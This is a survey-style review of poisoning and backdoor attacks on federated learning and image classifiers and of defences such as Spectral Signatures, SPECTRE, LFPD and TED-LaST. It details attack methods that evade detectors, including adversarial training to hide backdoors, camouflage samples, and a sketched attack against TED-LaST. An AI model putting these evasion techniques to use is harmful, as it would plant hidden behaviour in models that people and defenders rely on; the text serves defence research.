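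They also planted a backdoor with a bright square as the trigger. With 24% hostile clients, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 95% with Krum, 81% with the trimmed mean and 7% with averaging. A stronger setting of the same attack reached a 100% ASR against averaging on handwritten digits. The attacker did not need the honest clients' data or need to know which aggregation rule the server used.

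### Attacks designed for one rule

Attackers who know the aggregation rule can do more damage. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. In each round, their attacker estimates whether each parameter is about to rise or fall and pushes it the other way. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large push and halves it until Krum would select the hostile update. The other hostile clients send nearly identical updates, which makes Krum more likely to select it. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the most extreme honest ones.

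The attack raised a digit classifier's error from 11% to 75% with Krum, from 6% to 14% with the trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% with the median, when the attacker could see only the data and models on the clients it controlled. Flipping the labels on those clients' data, a static form of data poisoning, gave errors of 10%, 7% and 16% respectively. An attack designed for one rule could also fail against another. On a simpler model, the trimmed-mean attack left Krum's error unchanged at 14%, whereas the attack designed for Krum raised it to 70%.

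Fang and colleagues then adapted two defences against data poisoning. In both, the server measures how each update affects the model on a small trusted dataset and removes the most harmful updates. The first follows Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the spam defence, and measures the error rate. Under the trimmed-mean attack, it reduced the model's error only from 23% to 21%. The second measures the loss instead, and reduced the error to 12%, the same as without an attack. Under the Krum attack, however, the loss-based defence reduced the error only from 72% to 58%.

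Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, found that these attacks were far from the worst case. They searched for the largest perturbation that the rule would accept, instead of stopping at the first one that worked. They also tested several attack directions in a small simulation and used the most damaging one. The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 20% of 50 clients were hostile and the attacker couldn't see the honest clients' updates.

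| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss, attack of Baruch and colleagues | Loss, attack of Fang and colleagues | Loss, attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 19.8 | 43.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 12.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 12.6 | 39.1 |

With Krum, hostile clients making up 5% of the total were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. Both earlier attacks were already adaptive to some degree, but a researcher who had tested the trimmed mean against them would still have underestimated the possible loss by more than half.

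Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it, much like the singular-value decomposition (SVD) filter for spam. They designed an attack against DnC for an attacker who knew the method and the honest updates but not DnC's random choices. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for the strongest attack on the best earlier rule. DnC failed on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. An attacker who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, using a general attack that made no use of DnC's design and slightly outperformed the one made for DnC. When the attacker did not know the honest updates, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 12.7 points.

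### How many clients can an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* argues that such results have little to do with real systems. Two of its authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had designed such attacks themselves. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about \$25, so buying that many would cost \$6.25 billion, and the attacker would still have to break into them. An attacker could take over existing phones instead, but would have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients, but would probably control the server as well, and no averaging rule helps against a hostile server.

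They propose upper limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, in systems with thousands to billions of clients. Such systems also select only a few clients per round. If a share $p$ is hostile and the server selects $n$ clients at random, the chance that at least one hostile client takes part is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.01\%$ and $n=50$, this is about 0.5%, or one round in 200. Selecting 10 of the 50 clients per round had already weakened the attacks in the 2021 experiments. The loss fell from 43.1 to 15.8 points with Krum and from 45.0 to 9.8 points with the trimmed mean.

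Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm-bounding, a simple defence in which the server shrinks any update longer than a threshold $\tau$ down to length $\tau$ and then averages as usual. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number. The test was adaptive because the attacker knew $\tau$ and sent updates of exactly that length. Within the proposed limits, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one point on any of three datasets when the server used norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

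Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. With 1,000 clients holding different kinds of data, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while averaging and norm-bounding both reached 86.6%. This loss could be worse than the harm from the attack Krum is meant to stop.

The case for using no defence is weaker. With 0.01% of clients hostile, plain averaging lost 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on Purchase, a 100-class dataset. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results. The experiments selected at most 50 clients per round, whereas real systems select up to 5,000, according to the paper. With 5,000, the chance of selecting a hostile client rises from 0.5% to 39%, and one such client is enough to ruin a plain average. Norm-bounding would limit that client to one five-thousandth of the total weight.

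The argument also depends on keeping out fake clients. Fang and colleagues assume the attacker can register many of them, which costs far less than buying phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator already prevents this, and say that an operator who can't should fix the problem before using federated learning. In a small federation of ten hospitals, a single hostile hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely because contracts bind the hospitals and professionals maintain their software, but experiments on averaging rules can't test that judgement about institutions.

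Their conclusions cover only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour on a few inputs, so norm-bounding's good results may not extend to backdoors. *BackFed* (2025) provides common datasets, threat models and measures for backdoor attacks on federated image and language models. It is meant to make results comparable, since earlier studies used different set-ups. Users still need to choose a share of hostile clients that matches the system they want to protect, because a defence that works when 0.1% of clients are hostile may fail at 20%.

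### Acting again in every round

Someone who poisons a fixed dataset has to commit to the poison before training starts. A hostile client in a federation receives the new model whenever the server selects it. The attacker can see what the last update achieved and adjust the next one. The attack is then a strategy $\pi$ that chooses each update from the models seen so far:

$$V_t=\pi(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_t).$$

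A sequence of updates fixed in advance is a special case of a strategy that responds to training, so the worst case over all such strategies is at least as bad as the worst fixed sequence. Testing a defence only with prepared updates can therefore miss attacks that adapt. It is mainly model poisoners who can adapt in this way. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a data poisoner can't see the model being trained, and so has to prepare the bad examples at the start.

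Small biases can also add up. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the error rose as the attacker poisoned more of the rounds. A server could return to an earlier model when the training error suddenly rises, but under their attack the training error kept falling as usual. When they let the server keep the model from the round with the lowest test error, the error under attack fell from 28% to 11% with the median, but only from 75% to 69% with Krum.

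For an attack to build up over many training rounds, its changes to the model have to push in the same direction. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observed in *PoisonedFL* that earlier attacks coordinated the hostile clients within each round but not between rounds, so their effects partly cancelled out. If an attacker shifts a parameter by 0.5 in each of 100 rounds, the total is 50 when every shift has the same sign, but typically only about 5 when the signs are random. Their attack therefore keeps the direction consistent across rounds. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack that does not require the hostile clients to collude.

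An attacker can succeed without having its update selected in every round. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a federation of ten clients in which Krum selected the hostile client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker caused the intended misclassification, and the model still performed well on ordinary inputs because the hostile client had trained for that too.

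## Finding backdoored examples by their internal representations

A trainer can hardly detect a backdoor from accuracy on ordinary inputs, but one who has the training data can search it for the poisoned examples instead. Comparing raw images doesn't help much, because a trigger of a few pixels changes a photograph far less than photographs differ from one another. Since 2018, researchers have therefore applied outlier filters to the numbers a network computes internally.

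A deep network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list from one of the last layers is the image's representation, or latent representation. It encodes high-level features of the image, and the final layer uses it to choose a label.

Suppose an attacker adds a grey pixel to photographs of planes and labels them "bird". The network can recognise real birds by their beaks and feathers. The poisoned photographs have neither, so the network has to rely on the pixel, and the pixel's signal must outweigh everything that indicates a plane. The representations of these photographs should therefore differ from those of real birds. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the latent separability assumption. Under this assumption, poisoned and clean examples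 form two separate groups in the attacker's target class, while every other class forms a single group.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter. Their attacker can poison the data and knows the network design and training method, but the user does the training. The filter has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
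2. For each class, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every example and subtract the class average $\hat R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along $v$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. A defender who expects at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples in a class removes $1.5\,\varepsilon$ of them.
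6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Concentrated poison could evade the singular-value decomposition (SVD) filter for spam by creating its own main direction of variation. Spectral Signatures looks for this direction and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

The method works when the two groups are far apart compared with their spread. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and let both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the variance along the line that joins the two averages is

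$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

and in any direction at right angles to that line it is $\sigma^2$. In a hypothetical class of 100 examples, 95 clean points are centred at 0 with a variance of 1. Five poisoned points have the same variance and are centred at either 10 or 1 along one direction.

| | Poison centred at 10 | Poison centred at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along that direction | 5.75 | 1.05 |
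| Average of the whole class | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score of a poisoned point at the centre of its group | 90 | 0.9 |
| Clean points expected to score higher | 0 of 95 | 33 of 95 |

With the poison at 10, the direction stands out, and removing the seven highest-scoring points removes all five poisoned ones. With the poison at 1, the extra variance of 0.05 is smaller than the random variation in a sample of 100, so the filter would probably choose a different direction. Even with the right direction, it would remove mostly clean points.

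Tran and colleagues proved that the filter separates the groups almost completely if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. At 5% poison and unit variance, the condition requires a distance of about 11. The poison at a distance of 10 narrowly fails the condition but is still easy to remove, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. At 1% poison, the required distance rises to about 24, which suggests that attackers who use less poison are harder to catch.

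In CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images, each with a small coloured mark and a false label, to a class of 5,000 images. The filter left at most ten poisoned images in 14 of the 16 main tests. In the other two, the backdoor had worked least well before filtering, which fits the formula's prediction that a weak backdoor produces less signal. In one of these, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74% before filtering, and the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images. But these were too few to restore the backdoor, and after retraining the ASR was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

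The same calculation on raw pixels failed to find the poison. The filter still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to increase the natural variation. They argued that the signature is a barrier for attackers because an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from producing it. But they tested only static attacks with visible marks and false labels.

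### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, relied on the same assumption. Their filter takes the output of the last hidden layer for every training example and compresses it to a few numbers. It then splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre. In their experiments, over 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

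Since k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender needs a further test for poison. One option is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network will mostly label real birds "bird" and planes with a trigger "plane". A quicker option is to compare the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half while poison formed a smaller cluster. The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which is high when two clusters describe the data well. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on film reviews, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Spectral Signatures to program code.

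How well poisoned examples separate from clean ones depends on the trigger as well as the network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering works poorly against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, because the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap.

### When the attacker trains the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, objected that these defences assume an attacker who doesn't know about them. Their own attacker controls the training, as in BadNets, and uses this control to hide the backdoor. The attacker trains a second network, the discriminator $D$, to tell from an image's representation $H(x)$ whether the image contains the trigger. The main network $f_\theta$ learns to classify images and to defeat the discriminator at the same time, by minimising

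$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big).$$

Here $B(x)$ is 1 for images with the trigger and 0 for the rest, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding matters relative to accuracy. If training succeeds, the two groups of representations become nearly identical, so a filter cannot separate them.

Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in a German traffic-sign dataset. They then ran the two filters on the network's representations, retrained on the remaining data and measured the attack success rate.

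| Network and data | Spectral Signatures, ordinary backdoor | Spectral Signatures, hidden backdoor | Activation Clustering, ordinary backdoor | Activation Clustering, hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |

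With the VGG network on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed about 46% of the target class and 53% of the poison, little better than removing images at random. Tan and Shokri's test of Activation Clustering favoured the defender, because they always removed the cluster with the larger share of poison.

These results depend on whose network supplies the representations. The ordinary and hidden attacks used the same poisoned images and differed only in how the attacker trained the network. A defender who has the data and can retrain could first train their own network, as Spectral Signatures requires. The filter would then find nearly all the poison, as the "ordinary backdoor" columns show. The attack therefore defeats a customer who checks the data with the supplier's network, but not a user who trains their own, as Tran and colleagues intended.

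Tan and Shokri also attacked a post-training defence that removes the neurons whose average output differs most between clean and triggered images. One attack, designed specifically for this defence, scales down the output of the backdoor's neurons so that the defence removes useful neurons first. Their general attack needed 1,000 passes through the data to resist the defence, compared with 30 for the two filters. Even then the defence could remove the backdoor, but only by reducing accuracy to 20%.

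### When the attacker controls only the data

A data poisoner can't add a term to the training objective, but some poisoned data still produces representations that are hard to separate from those of clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images in it. For most pairs of classes, the filter caught none of the poisoned images, while flagging at random would have caught about 15. This suggests that the poisoned images were less unusual than the clean ones. In the best case, the filter caught almost half.

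*Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced both an attack and a defence. The attack, TaCT, is source-specific, meaning the trigger works only on images from one class. In one version, the attacker puts the trigger on some cars and labels them "airplane". The attacker also puts the trigger on "cover" images from other classes but keeps their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer predicts the label, so the network has to combine it with the features of a car, which makes the trigger less dominant in the representation. Two existing methods for repairing backdoored models hardly affected TaCT. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10, one reduced the average ASR from 76% to 74% and the other from 98% to 92%.

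The defence in the same paper, SCAn, splits each representation into a part that identifies the class and a part that varies from image to image. It uses all the classes together to estimate the typical variation, then tests whether each class is better described as one group or two. SCAn defeated TaCT, but TaCT exploits a weakness of earlier defences and was not designed to evade SCAn.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different weakness of Spectral Signatures: the direction in which a class varies most may reflect natural differences, such as the background, rather than poison. SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of the clean examples using statistics that a small amount of poison can't change much. It then rescales the representations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening.

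A hypothetical class with 5% poison shows why whitening helps. Suppose clean images vary with variance 25 along a "background" direction and 0.25 along a second direction, and the poison lies at a distance of 4 along the second. Before whitening, the total variance in the second direction is about 1, so Spectral Signatures picks the background direction. Whitening divides by the clean standard deviations, 5 and 0.5, which puts the poison 8 units away and raises the variance in its direction to about 4, compared with 1 for the background. Hayase and colleagues claimed that SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor whenever one of the benchmark attacks succeeds.

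### An attack on the shared assumption

Qi and colleagues then asked whether an attacker who controls only a small part of the data could prevent the separation. They considered two explanations. The network may learn an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. It may also learn the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its main task. Their attack counters both with correctly labelled images that contain the trigger.

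The attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes and gives only some of them the target label. These are the payload. Each of the others, called regularization samples, keeps its correct label. If an image with the trigger has a probability $\eta$ of keeping its label, the new label is

$$\tilde y=\begin{cases}\text{the target class} & \text{with probability } 1-\eta,\\ \text{the true class} & \text{with probability } \eta.\end{cases}$$

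A network that always followed the trigger would misclassify the regularization samples, so the trained network has to use the rest of the image too. TaCT's cover images have a similar effect, but this attack's trigger is meant to work on every class.

The regularization samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weak and varied triggers in the training data and a stronger one at test time. Qi and colleagues built two versions:

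- **Adap-Blend** blends a Hello Kitty picture into each image. The attacker divides the picture into 16 pieces and uses a random half of them, at 15% opacity, in each training image. Test images get the whole picture at 20% opacity. There is one regularization sample for every payload image.
- **Adap-Patch** uses four small patches. Each training image gets one of them, partly transparent, and each test image gets two at full opacity. There are two regularization samples for every payload image.

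The main tests trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload images, which is a poison rate of 0.3%. Counting the regularization samples, the attacker altered 0.6% of the data for Adap-Blend and 0.9% for Adap-Patch. Each cell below gives the share of payload images that the filter removed, then the ASR after retraining. Plain Blend uses the whole picture at 20% opacity in both training and testing, with no regularization samples.

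| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 100% / 1.1% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 87.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% / 96.4% | 33.1% / 65.2% | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 78.2% | 6.9% / 69.0% |
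| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 94.8% |

Both adaptive attacks survived all four filters, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. Plain Blend, a static attack, also survived every filter except SPECTRE, so much of the weakness of the three older filters comes from the low poison rate. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images in the Blend attack to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85% of them and SCAn removed 95%. The adaptive design made the clearest difference against SPECTRE, which stopped all six earlier attacks the researchers tested.

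The filters also removed clean images. Spectral Signatures doesn't identify which class the attacker has targeted, so it removed 225 images from each of the ten classes, 4.5% of the dataset in total. SPECTRE removed 225 images from only the most suspicious class. Against Adap-Patch, all 225 were clean, which suggests that SPECTRE selected the wrong class.

Qi and colleagues then removed parts of Adap-Blend to see which ones mattered against SPECTRE. When the attack had no regularization samples, SPECTRE removed 67% of the payload and the ASR fell to 9%. When it had no weakened and varied triggers, SPECTRE removed 28%, and the ASR was only 52% even before the defence. Plain Blend could not evade SPECTRE just by using fewer poisoned images. When it used only 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

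The attack works only within a limited range of settings. Increasing the number of regularization samples from 0 to 450 lowered Adap-Blend's ASR without a defence from 89% to 57%. With 50 payload images its ASR was 18%, and with 1,000 the filters began to detect the poison. Adap-Patch still reached an ASR of 75% with 50 payload images.

The results also varied with the dataset and network. On German traffic signs, Spectral Signatures removed 74% of the Adap-Patch payload and 43% of the Adap-Blend payload, but it also discarded 25% and 18% of the clean data. SPECTRE removed none of either payload, but it also missed plain Blend and TaCT completely, so its failure can't be attributed to the adaptive design. SCAn removed all of TaCT's poison on CIFAR-10 but none of it on traffic signs. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the payload in both adaptive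 attacks.

The attacks evaded one family of defences but remained vulnerable to others. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, reduced the ASR of Adap-Patch to 2.2%. STRIP, which mixes each incoming image with clean ones and measures how the prediction changes, caught 99.9% of the Adap-Patch test images. An attacker can make the test-time trigger less conspicuous, but the attack then succeeds less often. With a single patch, STRIP caught only 5% of the images, and the ASR was 26%.

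Qi and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to any one of the four filters. An attacker who tuned the poison against SPECTRE might do better, so the figures in the table are lower bounds on the worst case. Better defences may also be possible, because poisoned and clean representations still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best straight boundary between them. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make the two groups indistinguishable.

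### Defences against the new attacks

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch have since become standard tests for new defences. Both were designed to evade filters that rely on separability, so they are only static attacks against any later defence that works differently.

*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) tries to restore the separation. The method finds ten corner points in each training image and compares the small patches around them with those in other images. Images with the same trigger tend to have matching patches. During training, the method pulls the representations of very similar images together. Regularization samples, which the attacker adds as camouflage, have the same trigger as the payload but belong to other classes, so they pull the payload away from the clean images of the target class and help expose it. The defender then uses a small set of trusted images to determine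 what is normal, removes outliers, and trains the model to forget the suspected poison.

LFPD detected essentially all the poisoned images from TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean images. The ASR fell to 0.1%, 4.8% and 6.3% respectively. These figures are optimistic, because Guo and colleagues chose each detection threshold to give the best balance of true and false alarms, which a defender can't do without knowing which images are poisoned. They also measured the ASR with the weak triggers from training. Both Adap attacks use stronger triggers at test time, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge would raise the ASR.

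The test used only these three attacks, all of which predate LFPD. An attacker who knew that LFPD matches corners could try a smooth trigger that has none, or vary the trigger so much that few patches match. Guo and colleagues did not try such an attack, so it is unclear whether it would keep a high ASR.

The word "adaptive" can hide this problem. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger-reconstruction method against six published attacks they call "evade-adaptive", one of which is BadNets, from 2017.

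Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) tracks a sample through the layers of the network instead of using its representation in only one layer. At each layer, TED finds the nearest example of the class that the network predicts for the sample, and records where that example ranks among the sample's neighbours. In a hypothetical case, the nearest bird to a clean bird photograph might rank 3rd, 1st, 1st and 1st in four successive layers. For a plane with a trigger that makes the network predict "bird", the nearest bird might rank 90th, 70th, 20th and 1st, because the image's representation starts among the planes and moves to the birds only in the later layers. TED treats samples with unusual sequences of ranks as malicious.

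In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) re-examined TED, which some of them had helped to develop, and found that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch also got past it. They attribute the failure partly to the fact that TED treats all layers equally, while poisoned samples may differ from clean ones in only a few. Their new version, TED-LaST, uses class labels to track each sample's path more closely and gives more weight to the informative layers.

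Mo and colleagues went further than the LFPD work by building stronger attacks. Their Enhanced Adaptive Attacks combine correctly labelled triggered images and partial triggers, both used by Qi's group, with target mapping, in which the same trigger leads to different target classes depending on the image's true class or the trigger's strength. TED-LaST achieved a precision above 90% against all the adaptive attacks they tested, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious samples caught, was above 85%. A detector with exactly 90% precision and an 85% F1 score would still miss about a fifth of the malicious samples.

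TED-LaST is named after the three tricks in these attacks, "laundry", "slow release" and "target mapping". The attacks are therefore new combinations of methods that the defence was designed to counter. As Mo and colleagues define them, the attacks change the triggers and labels but do not exploit how TED-LaST tracks samples or assigns weights to layers. An attacker aiming at TED-LaST itself could train surrogate networks, compute the weights TED-LaST would give their layers, and search for poisoned images whose path through the most heavily weighted layers resembles that of clean images.

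## Training algorithms tested by their own authors

In-training defences change the training procedure, unlike Spectral Signatures and similar filters. The people who propose such a defence often also run the first adaptive attacks on it. They know the method best, but they have little reason to look for a better attack once the first few have failed. Their results are most informative when the attack targets the assumption behind the defence, works against an undefended network, and has enough computation to find good poison.

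### Gradient matching

Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an attack into the training procedure in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. The attack was gradient matching, which several of them had helped to develop in *Witches' Brew*. The attacker wants the trained network to give a false label $y_t$ to one particular photograph $x_t$, the target. The target stays unaltered and need not be in the training set. Instead, the attacker makes small changes $\delta_i$ to correctly labelled photographs from class $y_t$, so that learning from them has the same effect as learning the false label. In simplified form, the attacker solves

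$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(g_t,\,g_p(\delta)\big),\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_t,y_t,\theta),\qquad g_p(\delta)=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,y_i,\theta).$$

A training step of size $\eta$ that fits the poison changes the loss on the target's false label by about

$$-\eta\,g_t^{\top}g_p=-\eta\,\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert\cos(g_t,g_p).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, each step that improves the network on the poison also moves its prediction for the target towards the false label. If they are at right angles, the poison has almost no effect on the target. The attacker has to compute both gradients on a surrogate network, because the victim's network doesn't exist yet.

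### Generating poison during training

Ordinary adversarial training protects against test-time attacks. For each batch of images, the defender finds the small changes that raise the network's loss most, then trains on the changed images with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\Delta\in S}\mathcal{L}(x+\Delta,y,\theta)\Big].$$

Geiping and colleagues replaced these test-time attacks with poisoning. A poisoner and a defender can both alter the same training images, so any algorithm for making poison can also help the defender. The defender doesn't know the real target, so the method practises on random ones:

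1. Take a batch of 128 training images.
2. Assign each image to a poison group with probability $s=0.75$, and otherwise to a target group. On average this gives 96 poison images and 32 targets.
3. Choose a false label for the targets. With gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison group.
4. Run five steps of the attack, changing the poison images so that training on them would push the targets towards the false label.
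5. Rejoin the two groups, give every image its correct label, and update the network.

The original attack took 250 steps. Five are enough here partly because the defender can compute gradients on the actual network, while a real attacker needs a surrogate.

Two common ways of varying training images are special cases of training against an attack. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, amounts to training against an attacker who superimposes a faint copy of the target. Cutout, which covers part of an image with a grey patch, amounts to training against an attacker who uses a grey patch as a trigger.

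### Results and cost

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network. In the "transfer" setting, the defender retrains only the last layer of a network whose other layers the attacker knows exactly. Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope move the poison's internal representations towards the target's. MetaPoison approximates the two-level poisoning problem by simulating several training steps on many networks. The last two columns show the success rate when the defender practised against the same attack and against gradient matching, respectively.

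| Attack | Setting | No defence | Practised on same attack | Practised on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | New network | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | New network | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning all layers | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching, squared-error version | Transfer | 95% | 0% | 5% |
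| Hidden Trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected against the other attacks, sometimes better than training against those attacks directly. But most rows come from 20 trials or fewer, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. The MetaPoison row is also a static test, because Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poison.

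When the defender trained a new network, the new method lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. In the transfer setting, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering did better than the new method. Both stopped Bullseye Polytope completely, kept accuracy above 91% and took less than ten minutes. Bullseye Polytope crowds many poisoned images around the target, which makes them easy to filter. The new method's performance also depended heavily on $s$. Bullseye Polytope succeeded against it in 90% of trials with $s=0.25$, 70% with $s=0.5$ and 10% with $s=0.75$.

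Patch triggers were harder to defend against because the defender has to guess what the patch looks like. When the defender trained against patches of random noise, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 70% to 30% for a noisy trigger, but only from 80% to 66% for a small Firefox logo. Pasting in patches from other training images lowered both rates to about 26%. A more elaborate simulated attack can produce a worse defence. Optimising the patches used in training took about six hours and left the logo's ASR at 80%.

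### Why surrogate attacks fail

Poison computed on an ordinarily trained surrogate fails against this defence. Geiping and colleagues don't count this as evidence of robustness, because almost any change to training, such as a different learning rate, would also make the attacker's gradients wrong. They found that the best adaptation was to train the surrogate with exactly the same defence and settings, and they used such surrogates for the adaptive tests in the table.

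They also tried to simulate the defence's perturbations while optimising the poison. This weakened the attack because the random changes obscured the gradient. An experimenter who ran only that version could have called the test adaptive and reported a result too favourable to the defence.

Plots of the internal representations suggest why the better adaptation also failed. In an undefended network, Bullseye Polytope moves poisoned images onto the target, which then takes their label. In the defended network, the poisoned images no longer gather around the target. Those that do come close get the target's true label rather than their training label, as if they were mislabelled pictures of the target's class. This mechanism is plausible, and Geiping and colleagues suggest it may make the defence hard to bypass even with better attacks.

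The search for such attacks was short, however. Training the surrogate took about four hours, making the poison about five minutes, and training the victim another four hours, so a figure based on 20 trials needed about 160 hours on a graphics card. To save computation, the experimenters ran each optimisation only once, without the restarts used in some earlier work. MetaPoison had used 24 surrogates. Training that many with the new defence would take about 100 hours. A determined attacker could spend that long on a single target, but an experimenter would need 2,000 hours for 20 trials.

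### Examples that the network learns too quickly

Other in-training defences try to identify the poison as training proceeds. Li, Lyu and colleagues proposed Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) in 2021. It relies on the observation that the loss on backdoored examples drops abruptly in the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). As Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, ABL isolates a few examples with the lowest early losses, trains on the rest, and unlearns the isolated ones in the last few epochs. Unlearning reverses the usual aim of training and raises the loss on the isolated set $D_s$:

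$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(D\setminus D_s,\theta)-\mathcal{L}(D_s,\theta).$$

ABL can break the link between the trigger and the label by unlearning only a few poisoned examples, but it relies on the network learning the backdoor quickly. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) attacked this assumption with a label-specific backdoor, in which the false label depends on the image's true class. The network first has to recognise the true class, so it can't learn the backdoor much faster than its ordinary task. Without a surrogate or any optimisation, the attack reached an ASR of 93.9% against ABL on German traffic signs at a low poison rate.

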